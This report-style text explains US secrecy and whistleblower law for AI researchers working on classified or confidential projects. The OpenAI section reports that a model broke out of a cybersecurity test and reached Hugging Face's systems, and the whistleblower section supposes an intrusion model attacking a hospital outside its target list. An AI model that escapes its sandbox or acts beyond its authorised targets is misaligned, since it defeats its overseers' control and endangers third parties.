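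Prosecutors have historically concentrated on cleared people who give secrets to foreign agents, and on the agents themselves. The best-known attempt to prosecute anyone else was *United States v. Rosen*, against two lobbyists for a pro-Israel group who had received defence information from a Pentagon analyst and allegedly passed it on. In 2006 the judge ruled that the Espionage Act could apply to people without clearances, but that for information rather than documents, the government had to prove a bad-faith purpose to harm the US or help a foreign government. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009. Judges in later cases against government insiders have declined to require proof of intent to harm, so an outsider cannot be sure that the *Rosen* standard would apply.

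The Congressional Research Service found that, as of 2017, the US government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked secrets. In 2019 the government charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, under the Espionage Act. He pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information, and went free because he had already spent more than five years in a British prison. Because of the plea, no US appeals court ruled on whether the First Amendment protects a publisher in his position. Someone who never signed a secrecy agreement has better constitutional arguments than a former official, but they might still fail.

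### How company agreements differ

AI companies also require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which can cover far more than Form 312, including business plans and unflattering test results that no official would classify. The company usually enforces them by dismissing the employee or suing for damages and a court order. The employee might also lose bonuses or shares, which can be worth millions of dollars at a leading AI company. The company can waive its agreement at any time, but only the government can release someone from Form 312.

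Breaking a company agreement is not in itself a crime, even if the information is important to national security. An employee who tells a friend that an unreleased model can design viruses has probably broken a contract, but has not disclosed classified information if the information fails the government control test. If the company also holds a classified contract, the employee may have signed both a company agreement and a government one, and would need to know which covers each fact.

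But stealing trade secrets can be a crime. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who takes a trade secret for someone's economic benefit, knowing it will harm the owner, can get up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 if they mean to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences for copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese firms. An employee who reveals a dangerous capability to warn people, with no economic benefit to anyone, would not be committing the ordinary trade secret offence, though the company could still sue.

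Trade secret law would also treat the three hard examples differently. A secret that becomes generally known stops being a trade secret, although the person who leaked it remains liable. An employee can keep using the general skills and knowledge they brought to the job. Anyone who independently works out a company's method from public papers may use and publish it, although a former employee's main difficulty would be proving that they did not copy it.

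## What a researcher may tell family, colleagues and the public

People who sign a secrecy agreement still have to answer ordinary questions about their work. The NSA (1955) noted in a staff guide that employees often asked "What and how much may I say?" and sometimes misunderstood the rules. The same conditions for access to classified information apply to every listener. Most of the difficulty comes from unclassified facts connected to the secret work, such as the employer's name, a job title or a paper on a related method.

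### Family

US secrecy rules make no exception for spouses, partners or parents. Even a husband who has a clearance through his own job may not be told a secret, because he lacks a need to know.

Most researchers can at least tell their family where they work. In an employee manual released under the Freedom of Information Act, the NSA (2011) allows staff to tell family and friends that they work for the agency, but not to discuss its specific activities, people or organisation. Staff should ask relatives not to publicise the connection, and should avoid revealing it to anyone who is not a US citizen. They can name the NSA when applying for credit or housing, but should otherwise put "Department of Defense" or "the government". The agency may have changed this advice since 2011.

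The manual recommends preparing a generic job title, such as computer scientist or mathematician, and warns against acting mysteriously, because that attracts attention. An older handbook is more detailed. It is attributed to the NSA, but circulates in a retyped copy whose authenticity is unverified. Under its advice, a linguist could admit to being a linguist but not name the language, and a cryptanalyst, or code-breaker, should say "research analyst". By the same logic, someone who trains models to recognise one country's missile launchers could probably say that she works on image recognition, but not what is in the images.

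Some people cannot name their real employer. CIA officers under cover tell friends, and sometimes relatives, that they work somewhere else. Staff of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, could not name it until 1992 because the government kept its existence secret. In AI, the most likely equivalent is a well-known company with a secret government customer. An engineer there could name the company but not the customer. If her link to the project is itself classified, she should ask the security staff for an approved explanation rather than invent one.

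Cleared researchers must also tell the government about the people close to them. *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires everyone with access to classified information to report any continuing relationship with a foreigner that involves affection, obligation or intimacy. They must also report contacts with foreigners in which they exchange personal information, even if they have only met the person online. They don't have to report casual public contact.

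People with access to Top Secret information must also report a marriage, a partner who lives with them, and any foreign roommate who stays for more than 30 days. The report on a new spouse includes their name, citizenship, and date and place of birth. A researcher who reports a partner still may not tell that partner about the classified project.

The Department of Defense's *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2020) extends the requirement to report marriages and live-in partners to the department's cleared staff at every clearance level. It covers contractors only if their contract applies it, but ODNI's rules do cover them. The DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees security at cleared companies, checks compliance during inspections.

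The older NSA handbook banned close relationships with any foreigner unless the agency granted a waiver, and warned that even an approved marriage could affect later postings. ODNI asks staff only to report such relationships, but lets agencies add stricter rules.

### Why marital privilege does not help

Marital privilege limits what a court can make people reveal, but it does not authorise a researcher to share classified information with a spouse. In federal criminal cases, a witness can usually refuse to testify against their spouse. The Supreme Court held in *Trammel v. United States* (1980) that this choice belongs to the witness alone. Courts also generally protect what spouses have told each other in confidence.

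Suppose an engineer tells her husband that her laboratory has a model that can break a certain cipher. Marital privilege might make it harder to prosecute her, but she has still told a secret to someone with no right to hear it. The privilege does not stop him from repeating the secret, and if he mentions it in a message to a friend, her agency can use the message to revoke her clearance. Courts also generally do not apply the privilege to conversations in which spouses plan a crime together.

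### The Petraeus and Bolton cases

The best-known case of disclosure to someone close is that of David Petraeus, who commanded the international forces in Afghanistan before becoming CIA director. Just Security's *Lessons from Petraeus's Guilty Plea for Trump's Classified Docs Investigation* summarises the court papers. Petraeus kept notebooks that contained the identities of covert officers, war strategy and accounts of his discussions with the president. He told Paula Broadwell, who was writing his biography and with whom he was having an affair, that the notebooks were "highly classified", in a conversation that she recorded. He later left them at her home for several days in August 2011. Broadwell was an army reserve officer with a security clearance, but writing a biography gave her no need to know.

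When Petraeus left the CIA in November 2012, he signed a form certifying that he had no classified material, although the notebooks were still in his house. He had also told the FBI that he had never given Broadwell any. Prosecutors charged him only with removing and keeping classified material, not with disclosing it or with lying to the FBI. They agreed to probation and a $40,000 fine, according to MPR News' *Petraeus reaches plea deal with Justice Department* (2015), but the judge more than doubled the fine. Some FBI agents reportedly thought the deal was too lenient and feared it would make prison sentences harder to get in later cases.

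In October 2025 a grand jury indicted John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser in 2018 and 2019, on eight counts of transmitting national defence information and ten of unlawfully retaining it. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the indictment alleged that he had used personal email and an encrypted messaging app to send "diary" notes to two relatives. ABC News reported that the notes came to more than a thousand pages, and its sources identified the relatives as his wife and daughter.

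Bolton pleaded guilty in June to one count of retaining secrets, according to Scripps News' *Former national security advisor John Bolton pleads guilty in classified documents case* (2026). Petraeus's case also involved a retention count. On the day set for Bolton's sentencing in December, FOX 5 DC's *Former Trump adviser John Bolton faces sentencing for sending classified material* (2026) described his crime as sending secrets to relatives, which was not the count he admitted.

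Neither plea therefore produced a ruling on someone who only talks to a spouse. Prosecutors may find retention of documents easier to prove, since the documents are physical evidence and a conversation usually leaves none. Notes, chat logs and copied files at home are thus a bigger criminal risk for an AI researcher than a remark to a spouse, although both break the secrecy agreement.

### Colleagues

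Need to know also applies between cleared colleagues. According to the older NSA handbook, supervisors decide who has a need to know, and staff who are unsure must ask before sharing anything.

Some NSA offices flash red lights when uncleared people such as repairmen are nearby, according to the agency's 2011 manual, so that staff can cover papers and watch what they say. Cleared engineers get no such warning in a canteen they share with uncleared colleagues.

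These rules can waste a lot of research effort. Suppose an engineer is about to spend three months on a training method that a colleague knows has already failed in a classified project. The colleague cannot tell her, because the failure may itself be secret, and a deliberate hint would also be a disclosure. He can ask his supervisor to arrange access for the engineer, or ask a classification officer whether he may share the general lesson without the result, but either could take weeks.

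Co-authors without a clearance create a similar problem. The University of Washington requires researchers to set up an approved security programme in their department before they begin classified work, so a professor there could not bring in a student informally and complete the paperwork later. If the professor also writes open papers with the student, he has to keep classified results from guiding their choice of experiments. That is hard to do, and it is even harder to prove that he has done it.

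Clearance and export rules limit what a researcher may tell foreign colleagues, and the researcher may also have to report a friendship with one. The Department of Defense does not require reports of contact with foreigners that occurs solely as part of official duties and involves no bond of affection. A researcher would not have to report a weekly project meeting, but would probably have to report regular weekends away together.

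A lawyer's duty of confidentiality does not authorise a client to reveal secrets. A researcher can normally discuss dates, contracts and unclassified events, and the lawyer can ask the agency for access if the case turns on classified facts. The agency may refuse. In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), a former Los Alamos scientist had written a book about China's nuclear weapons programme, and the government would not let his lawyer see the disputed passages. An appeals court told the trial judge to try to settle the classification dispute first, using secret submissions from the government, before deciding whether the lawyer had a right to see the text. An author may therefore have to argue about a passage that their own lawyer has never read. (Separate rules cover reports of wrongdoing to inspectors and Congress.)

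Therapists also keep what they hear confidential, but that does not entitle them to hear secrets. A researcher can talk about exhaustion, a bullying manager or the strain of hiding things from a partner without describing what the model does. The Defense Department's reporting list does not include ordinary counselling for grief or a failing marriage, though some researchers may avoid therapy because they fear for their clearance. The list is fairly narrow and covers court-ordered treatment, hospitalisation, certain serious diagnoses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and conditions that substantially impair judgement or reliability. ODNI separately requires reports of alcohol and drug treatment.

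Confiding in a cleared colleague may put a researcher's career at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires people with clearances to report a cleared colleague's apparent mental health problems if they have reason to believe the problems may affect that colleague's ability to protect secrets. The rule could help identify a real danger, but it also gives people a reason to hide distress from those best placed to notice it.

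### How prepublication review works

Prepublication review is official screening of what a current or former cleared person wants to publish. The rules depend on which forms the author has signed and which agency is involved. Standard Form 312 contains no general promise to submit drafts. People who need sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that agencies hold under extra access controls, also sign Form 4414. That form requires them to submit anything that contains or describes such information, "including a work of fiction". Agencies also add their own rules. The table gives the rules of four agencies as described in Niemeyer's (2021) appeals court opinion in *Edgar v. Haines*.

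| Agency | What authors must submit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA, or intelligence matters on which the author had classified access | Usually 30 days; longer for long or complex texts |
| Department of Defense | Official information on military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to it | Submit papers 10 working days ahead, books 30 |
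| NSA | Private work, if the author doubts that everything in it is unclassified and approved for release | Goal of 25 days |
| ODNI | Anything that discusses ODNI, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days, as resources allow |

The Defense Department's rules also cover contractors who have had access to its information. An engineer at an AI company would normally ask the company's security officer first, who can check what the contract requires.

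The author should submit the complete draft to the agency before showing it to anyone without access, including an editor, a co-author or a conference's referees. A review after a preprint is posted comes too late, because the agency cannot recall the preprint.

Reviewers then check the draft for classified information and may refer it to any other agency with an interest in it. For instance, the Army might send a paper on code-breaking models to the NSA. The Defense Department also checks for export-controlled and other protected information, so its reviewers can object to a paper that contains nothing classified.

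If reviewers ask for deletions, the author can propose new wording or point to an official public source. All four agencies allow an internal appeal, and after that the author can go to court. Publishing before the review is finished is risky. The official who led the first review of John Bolton's memoir concluded that it contained no classified information, but Bolton published it in 2020 without formal written clearance. A judge declined to stop the book because copies were already widely distributed, but warned Bolton that he could lose his profits. The government dropped its lawsuit in 2021.

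### Marchetti and Snepp

Two court cases established that the government can enforce secrecy agreements. Victor Marchetti signed one when he joined the CIA in 1955. After resigning in 1969, he offered magazines an article about his experiences there that the government said contained classified information. In April 1972 the government got a court order against him.

Haynsworth (1972) wrote for the appeals court in *United States v. Marchetti* that Marchetti's secrecy agreement with the CIA was constitutional, but only for classified information that he had learned on the job and that was not already public. He remained free to criticise the CIA like any other citizen. The agency had to respond promptly to material he submitted for approval, within 30 days at most, and he could ask a court to review its decision.

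In that review, a court would decide only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public, not whether it deserved to be classified. Haynsworth reasoned that a fact that looks trivial to a judge might matter greatly to someone who knows the context. Judge Craven agreed with the result but not with this rule, and would have let an author show with clear evidence that a classification was arbitrary.

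The CIA first demanded 339 deletions from Marchetti's book, then cut the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. An author who accepts the agency's first response may therefore give up much that the agency does not need to protect.

Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, promised in 1968 to publish nothing about the CIA without approval. He later published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it, after leading officials to believe that he would. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information.

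In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court majority held that Snepp had broken his trust simply by skipping the review. It placed all his profits from the book in a constructive trust, which meant he had to hand them to the government. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. He also had to submit his future writing for review. The majority reasoned that nobody could measure the damage in money, and that a jury trial over punitive damages might force the CIA to reveal more secrets. The CIA's director had testified that books like Snepp's were making foreign sources and intelligence services reluctant to cooperate.

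Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens wrote that the agreement existed to protect classified information, which Snepp had not revealed, and that no statute, contract term or common-law rule authorised taking his profits. His objection is strong, because the penalty was the same as if Snepp had published secrets. But the majority had a practical point, since an author who decides alone what is safe to publish may not know why a detail matters. Losing profits is less of a deterrent for scientists, because research papers earn no royalties. A court order or the loss of a clearance would matter more to them.

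### Edgar v. Haines and the complaints about review

In 2019, five former government employees challenged the whole review system, with support from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute. The ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines* calls the submission rules and review standards "confusing, vague, and overbroad".

The CIA took eleven months to review one of Melvin Goodman's books, although it had usually needed less than two for his earlier ones. The review of Richard Immerman's history of the CIA took about six months. Immerman alleged that reviewers had cut information that government agencies had already published. After he appealed, he was able to print roughly 80% of what they had removed. Timothy Edgar did not contest the cuts to his work, partly to avoid delay and partly to stay on good terms with the reviewers. Several authors said they had written less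 because of the review system.

The appeals court accepted that the rules could reasonably make people censor themselves, which gave the authors a right to sue, but it ruled against them. Niemeyer compared review to a funnel, in which authors must submit a broad range of material but reviewers may remove only a narrow part of it. He wrote that terms such as "pertains to" were broad, but that an ordinary employee could tell what they covered. Reviewers could also remove facts that were already in the press, because a former official who repeats them lends them credibility. The agencies had set target times for review, and a few delays in reviewing books did not make the whole system unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Ratcliffe*.

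The funnel is a fair answer to the complaint that reviewers delete too much, but a weaker one to complaints about delay, because an author has to wait even if the agency removes nothing. In 1972 the same appeals court told the CIA that a review should never take more than 30 days, but in 2021 it accepted targets that agencies could miss. The 2021 ruling leaves room for a challenge to a particular delay, because the five authors had challenged the rules as a whole, not their application to any one book. Their experience also does not show how often reviews go wrong, because five plaintiffs are not a representative sample.

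AI researchers have more to lose from delay than most memoir writers. A six-month wait could make a paper miss its conference, and another group may publish the same result in the meantime.

### CVs, talks, papers and code

The NSA's 2011 manual requires review of research papers, conference briefings, internet postings, biographies, CVs and even book reviews if they relate to the agency, and staff are advised to allow 30 working days. Under the older handbook, staff who are looking for another job should have a classification officer check their CV and supply an unclassified job description. Machine learning engineers often put performance figures on their CVs, and a line such as "raised detection from 70% to 93%" could be the most sensitive one.

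To give a talk, NSA staff need a review of the text and approval from their managers and the public affairs office. The approval cannot cover questions not yet asked, so a speaker should decide beforehand which subjects she will not discuss. If she answers every question about one sensor and refuses every question about another, the audience may learn something from the difference.

Releasing code requires more care than releasing a paper, because much of the content is easy to overlook. A program's comments, test files, default settings and version history might name a customer or show which objects a classified model is designed to detect. A reviewer can read these, but nobody can inspect model weights in the same way. Releasing a model that the team has trained from scratch on public data is therefore much safer than releasing one from which it has tried to remove sensitive information.

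### Answering "do you have such a system?"

ODNI's definition of unauthorised disclosure includes the "confirmation" or "acknowledgement" of classified information, so even a nod can be a breach. The older NSA handbook recommends "no comment" and tells staff neither to confirm nor to deny press reports.

A researcher should send journalists to the public affairs office. Under ODNI's rules, people with any level of access must also report any journalist who approaches them for classified information, even if they reveal nothing.

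Discussing other people's work is safer but still carries some risk. A cleared researcher can usually say that a public model performs well on a public benchmark. If she adds that the result "sounds about right" for military use, listeners may reasonably suspect that she has seen secret results.

### Ten statements about one project

Suppose an engineer works for a well-known company on a secret model that finds decoy vehicles in satellite images. Her employment there is public, but the project's classification guide classifies the customer, the model's existence and its performance as Secret. The table shows how she should treat ten things she might want to say to people outside the project.

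| Statement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I work on machine learning." | Usually allowed | It gives only her general field. |
| "I work for this company." | Usually allowed | Her employer is public. |
| "I can't discuss my projects." | Usually allowed | It reveals nothing about them, and many people with ordinary company secrets say the same. |
| "Decoys fool most public image models." | Needs review | The fact may be public, but she would be speaking with inside knowledge. |
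| "My company has a defence contract for image analysis." | Needs review | Companies can often announce a contract in general terms, but this customer is secret. |
| "Led a team of six on computer vision for government." (on a CV) | Needs review | It could reveal the size and purpose of the project. |
| "Here is my code for training on public satellite photos." | Needs review | The settings or test files might come from the secret project. |
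| "I'm flying to this air base to test our software." | Forbidden | The destination could identify the customer. |
| "That news story about our decoy detector is wrong." | Forbidden | It confirms that the detector exists. |
| "We have a model that can spot decoys from orbit." | Forbidden | It discloses both the model and what it can do. |

Each answer depends on the project's guide, so the table could differ for another project. If only the accuracy were secret, an official might approve the last statement for release. If the engineer's link to the company were classified, she could not make the second statement. She can make the last statement to a teammate who has the right clearance and a need to know, in a room approved for such conversations.

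Officials can classify a combination of facts that are individually harmless, so a researcher should tell reviewers what she has already made public. A reviewer who sees only her paper may not connect it with her employer and CV.

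## How to report danger or wrongdoing in secret AI work

A researcher who believes a secret AI project is dangerous or illegal can lawfully report it to certain officials outside her management. The main ones are inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in government agencies, and members of the two congressional intelligence committees. US law protects her from some forms of retaliation if she reports the right kind of problem to the right person. People who do unclassified work at AI companies rely on other laws, which are newer and have more gaps.

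### Reporting an urgent concern

Suppose an engineer's company is building the NSA a model that plans and carries out intrusions into foreign computer networks. She thinks her team has not tested it enough to know whether it will attack only the targets on its list. Her managers disagree and plan to deploy it next month.

DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, explains that the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most federal employees, excludes the intelligence agencies. Their employees and contractors use a procedure that Congress created in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. (An engineer on an ordinary army contract would come under a separate law for defence contractors.)

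The 1998 procedure is for an "urgent concern", which can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, if it involves national security and is more than a disagreement about public policy. It can also be a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, or a reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern.

The engineer starts with a written complaint. Under the statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, she can send it to the Pentagon's inspector general or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG), who covers all the intelligence agencies. The NSA's inspector general can also accept it, but must pass it to the Pentagon's within seven days. If she cannot submit the complaint in writing, the office must write down what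 she says.

She then confirms that she intends to report the matter to Congress, and the inspector general has 14 days from that date to decide whether the complaint appears credible. A complainant who never mentions Congress may therefore wait indefinitely. Before December 2024, the 14 days began when the complaint arrived, and ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* still describes the old rule.

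The inspector general sends a credible complaint to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees with any comments. An agency head with a conflict of interest must return the complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it to the director of national intelligence and, for a Pentagon agency such as the NSA, also to the defence secretary.

If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the engineer can go to the committees herself. She must first tell the head of the agency, through the inspector general, what she will report, and then follow the agency's directions on how to contact the committees securely. No court can review the agency's or the inspector general's actions in this process. But as soon as she has filed her complaint, she may tell a committee member or aide that it exists and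 when she filed it, which at least lets the committee ask about it.

In December 2024, Congress extended the procedure to former employees and contractors. It also clarified that people can give classified information to an intelligence agency's inspector general even if they lack the clearance for it, as long as they follow the security rules. This permission overrides secrecy agreements and the usual bans on disclosure, but it does not allow anyone to take classified files home. The engineer should call the inspector general's office, say only that she has a classified complaint, and ask how to deliver it. PolicyRisk's text, current to September 2026, shows no later amendment.

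### The 2019 complaint

In August 2019, an intelligence employee complained about a telephone call between President Trump and a foreign leader. According to the Justice Department, the intelligence community's inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible. But the department concluded in *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", because the call was not an intelligence activity under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence. The director therefore did not have to send the complaint to Congress.

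The ICIG notified the committees of the dispute anyway, as the law required. The complaint became public within weeks and led to Trump's first impeachment. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. It has also removed the requirement that a complaint to the ICIG involve something under the director's authority.

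The director of national intelligence can still forbid the ICIG to start or finish an investigation if this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The director must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. Presidents have also claimed a constitutional right to limit what secret information Congress receives.

### Protection from retaliation

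The 1998 Act created a way to report but did not protect people who used it. President Obama added the first specific protections in Presidential Policy Directive 19 (2012), and Congress wrote them into law in 2014. Agencies may not dismiss, demote or transfer an employee, or revoke a clearance, as punishment for a protected disclosure. PolicyRisk's *Prohibited Personnel Practices in the Intelligence Community* lists the NSA and CIA among the agencies covered by the ban on job reprisals, but not the FBI, which has its own rules.

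A disclosure qualifies only if the employee reasonably believes that it shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing, though the belief need not be correct. ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections* lists breaches of federal law or rules, mismanagement, serious waste of public money, abuse of authority, and any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

Contractors' employees gained protection against job reprisals in 2018. Their clause in LegalFix's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* is slightly narrower than the one for agency employees, because it covers mismanagement only if it is "gross". If an NSA employee and a contractor's employee reported the same badly run test programme, the law might protect only the NSA employee.

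These rights are difficult to enforce. ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* explains that a person who suffers a reprisal must first take the case to their own agency's inspector general. They then have 60 days after the agency's final decision to ask the ICIG for a panel of three outside inspectors general. The ICIG can refuse, but if the panel meets, it has 270 days to decide. The agency head must consider the panel's recommendation but does not have to accept it.

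According to DeVine, the 2014 law does not let people sue over a clearance lost in retaliation. An agency can also defend itself by showing that it would probably have taken the same action anyway. This is easier in secret work because most people who handle classified material for years make some security mistake. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* that the protections are "toothless" without an independent body to enforce them. It adds that people whose identity leaks have no explicit remedy. Inspectors general must generally keep a complainant's name confidential, but this rule does not bind a journalist or a member of Congress who learns the name.

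The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, now before the House, would strengthen contractors' rights by protecting them from retaliation even when a federal employee orders it. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the House debated the bill on 30 November. It won a voice vote, but the House postponed the final vote because too few members were present.

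### Why the law does not protect disclosures to the press

The law does not protect disclosures of classified information to journalists, so even a researcher who gives a newspaper classified evidence of a crime may face prosecution. Judges in leak cases have generally not let defendants argue that the disclosure benefited the public.

The usual justification is that inspectors general and the committees can investigate a secret without spreading it. A newspaper's readers include foreign intelligence services, and a reporter may not know which detail would reveal a source or help an enemy defeat a system.

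Edward Snowden's case is the best-known argument on the other side. Snowden, who worked at the NSA for a contractor, gave journalists classified documents about the agency's surveillance programmes in 2013. He argued that the official channels did not protect contractors. DeVine's history partly supports him. Contractors could already use the 1998 procedure, but they had no specific protection from reprisals until 2018. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that one of the programmes he revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, went beyond what Congress had authorised. Judges of the secret surveillance court had repeatedly approved that programme, and the intelligence committees knew about it, so a complaint to either committee would probably not have stopped it. But Snowden also leaked a great deal about foreign spying that had little to do with Americans' rights, and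 a more selective channel might have kept that material secret.

### When inadequate safety tests fit no category

The law could easily fail to cover the engineer's worry about the NSA model. She thinks the model might do something harmful and that nobody has checked it properly, but she does not claim that anyone has stolen money or broken a statute. Whether the law protects her depends on what else she can show.

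| What the engineer can show | Closest category | Her likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Managers skipped a test that an agency rule required | Violation of a rule | Good |
| Officials told Congress that the model had passed a test it never took | False statement to Congress | Good |
| In a trial, the model attacked a hospital outside its target list, and managers still plan to deploy it | Danger to public safety | Fairly good |
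| Managers cut testing from six months to three weeks against the test team's written advice | Gross mismanagement | Uncertain |
| The team ran every required test, but she thinks the requirements are too weak | None | Poor |

The last situation may be the most common with new kinds of AI, because agencies have had little time to write testing rules and experts disagree about what the rules should require. Her managers could call her complaint a policy dispute, and DeVine notes that the protections do not cover policy disputes.

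She could argue that the model is a danger to public safety, but courts have interpreted similar words narrowly. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a case under the ordinary whistleblower law, an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. The court would not protect a warning about harm that could happen only in speculative or improbable conditions. Many AI safety concerns fit this description, because the feared outcome would be very serious but nobody can say how likely it is or when it would happen. An agency could also argue that a model used only on foreign networks does not endanger the "public".

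The definition of an urgent concern is more helpful, because a serious "deficiency" in the operation of an intelligence activity could include poor testing. So the engineer might have a complaint that an inspector general can send to Congress, but only weak protection if her company fires her for making it. She would improve her position by describing specific facts, such as a missing test, an observed failure, the people it could hurt and the planned deployment date, rather than a general belief that the model is unsafe.

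The inspector general would also need staff who can judge whether a test of an AI model was adequate. An auditor who can only compare the test report with a checklist will miss flaws in the checklist itself.

### What protects employees of AI companies

An engineer at a company with no government contract can usually discuss danger without revealing classified information, but she may still lose her job for it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that no single federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. Most whistleblower laws cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations.

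California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is an exception. It protects employees of leading AI developers who report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". Sayidali and colleagues object that the threshold for such a risk, more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, is too high. The law also protects employees who report that a developer has broken other parts of SB 53, including its duties to report on its models.

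SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An advertising engineer who happens to find an alarming test result would not qualify. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or authority to investigate. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

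Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would create the first federal protection written for AI workers. It would cover reports of violations of law and of substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security, and would stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. The proposal was still awaiting a vote in August. AI safety bills have generally struggled in Congress. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two of them that month.

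Grassley's bill would cover national security dangers, which the intelligence agencies' anti-reprisal law does not mention. An employee who warned that a commercial model could disable military networks might have clearer protection than an NSA contractor who gave the same warning about a secret model.

The push for such laws grew out of a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were still legal.

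### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Over the summer, an OpenAI model had broken out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate. OpenAI had also allowed METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine its records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

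OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared it with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI later told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

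The researchers describe three separate cases in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation. Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with people at other companies. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

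Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not published any specific violations either. So outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss personnel matters or confidential material in public. But the letter's claim that the rules were changing during the investigation is plausible, because nobody had conducted one quite like it before.

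The researchers' main complaint applies whatever OpenAI's motive, because safety staff who do not know what they may tell an outside evaluator will probably tell it less. SB 53 would not help much, because it does not protect disclosures to private evaluators such as METR. To be protected, an employee would have to give the same information to the attorney general, who may know much less about AI.

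### Whether internal channels are enough

Supporters of internal channels argue that these channels can correct a problem without exposing a secret. An inspector general can read the classified test results, question the people who ran the tests and take a serious complaint to Congress. In a company, a safety researcher who persuades a manager may get a model fixed the same week, while a public accusation could lead to months of legal argument. DeVine adds that employees who trust official channels are less likely to leak.

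The 2019 complaint is good evidence for this view because it reached Congress despite opposition from the Justice Department. Congress has also repaired several weaknesses in the system since 1998. The main evidence from companies is less direct. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its records, and their report showed how badly its models had behaved.

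Critics reply that the channels work poorly when the people who control them are implicated. In April 2020, Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, the ICIG who had handled the complaint. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general and his administration had put funding for their joint council on hold. An inspector general who knows this may hesitate to tell Congress that a project the president values is unsafe.

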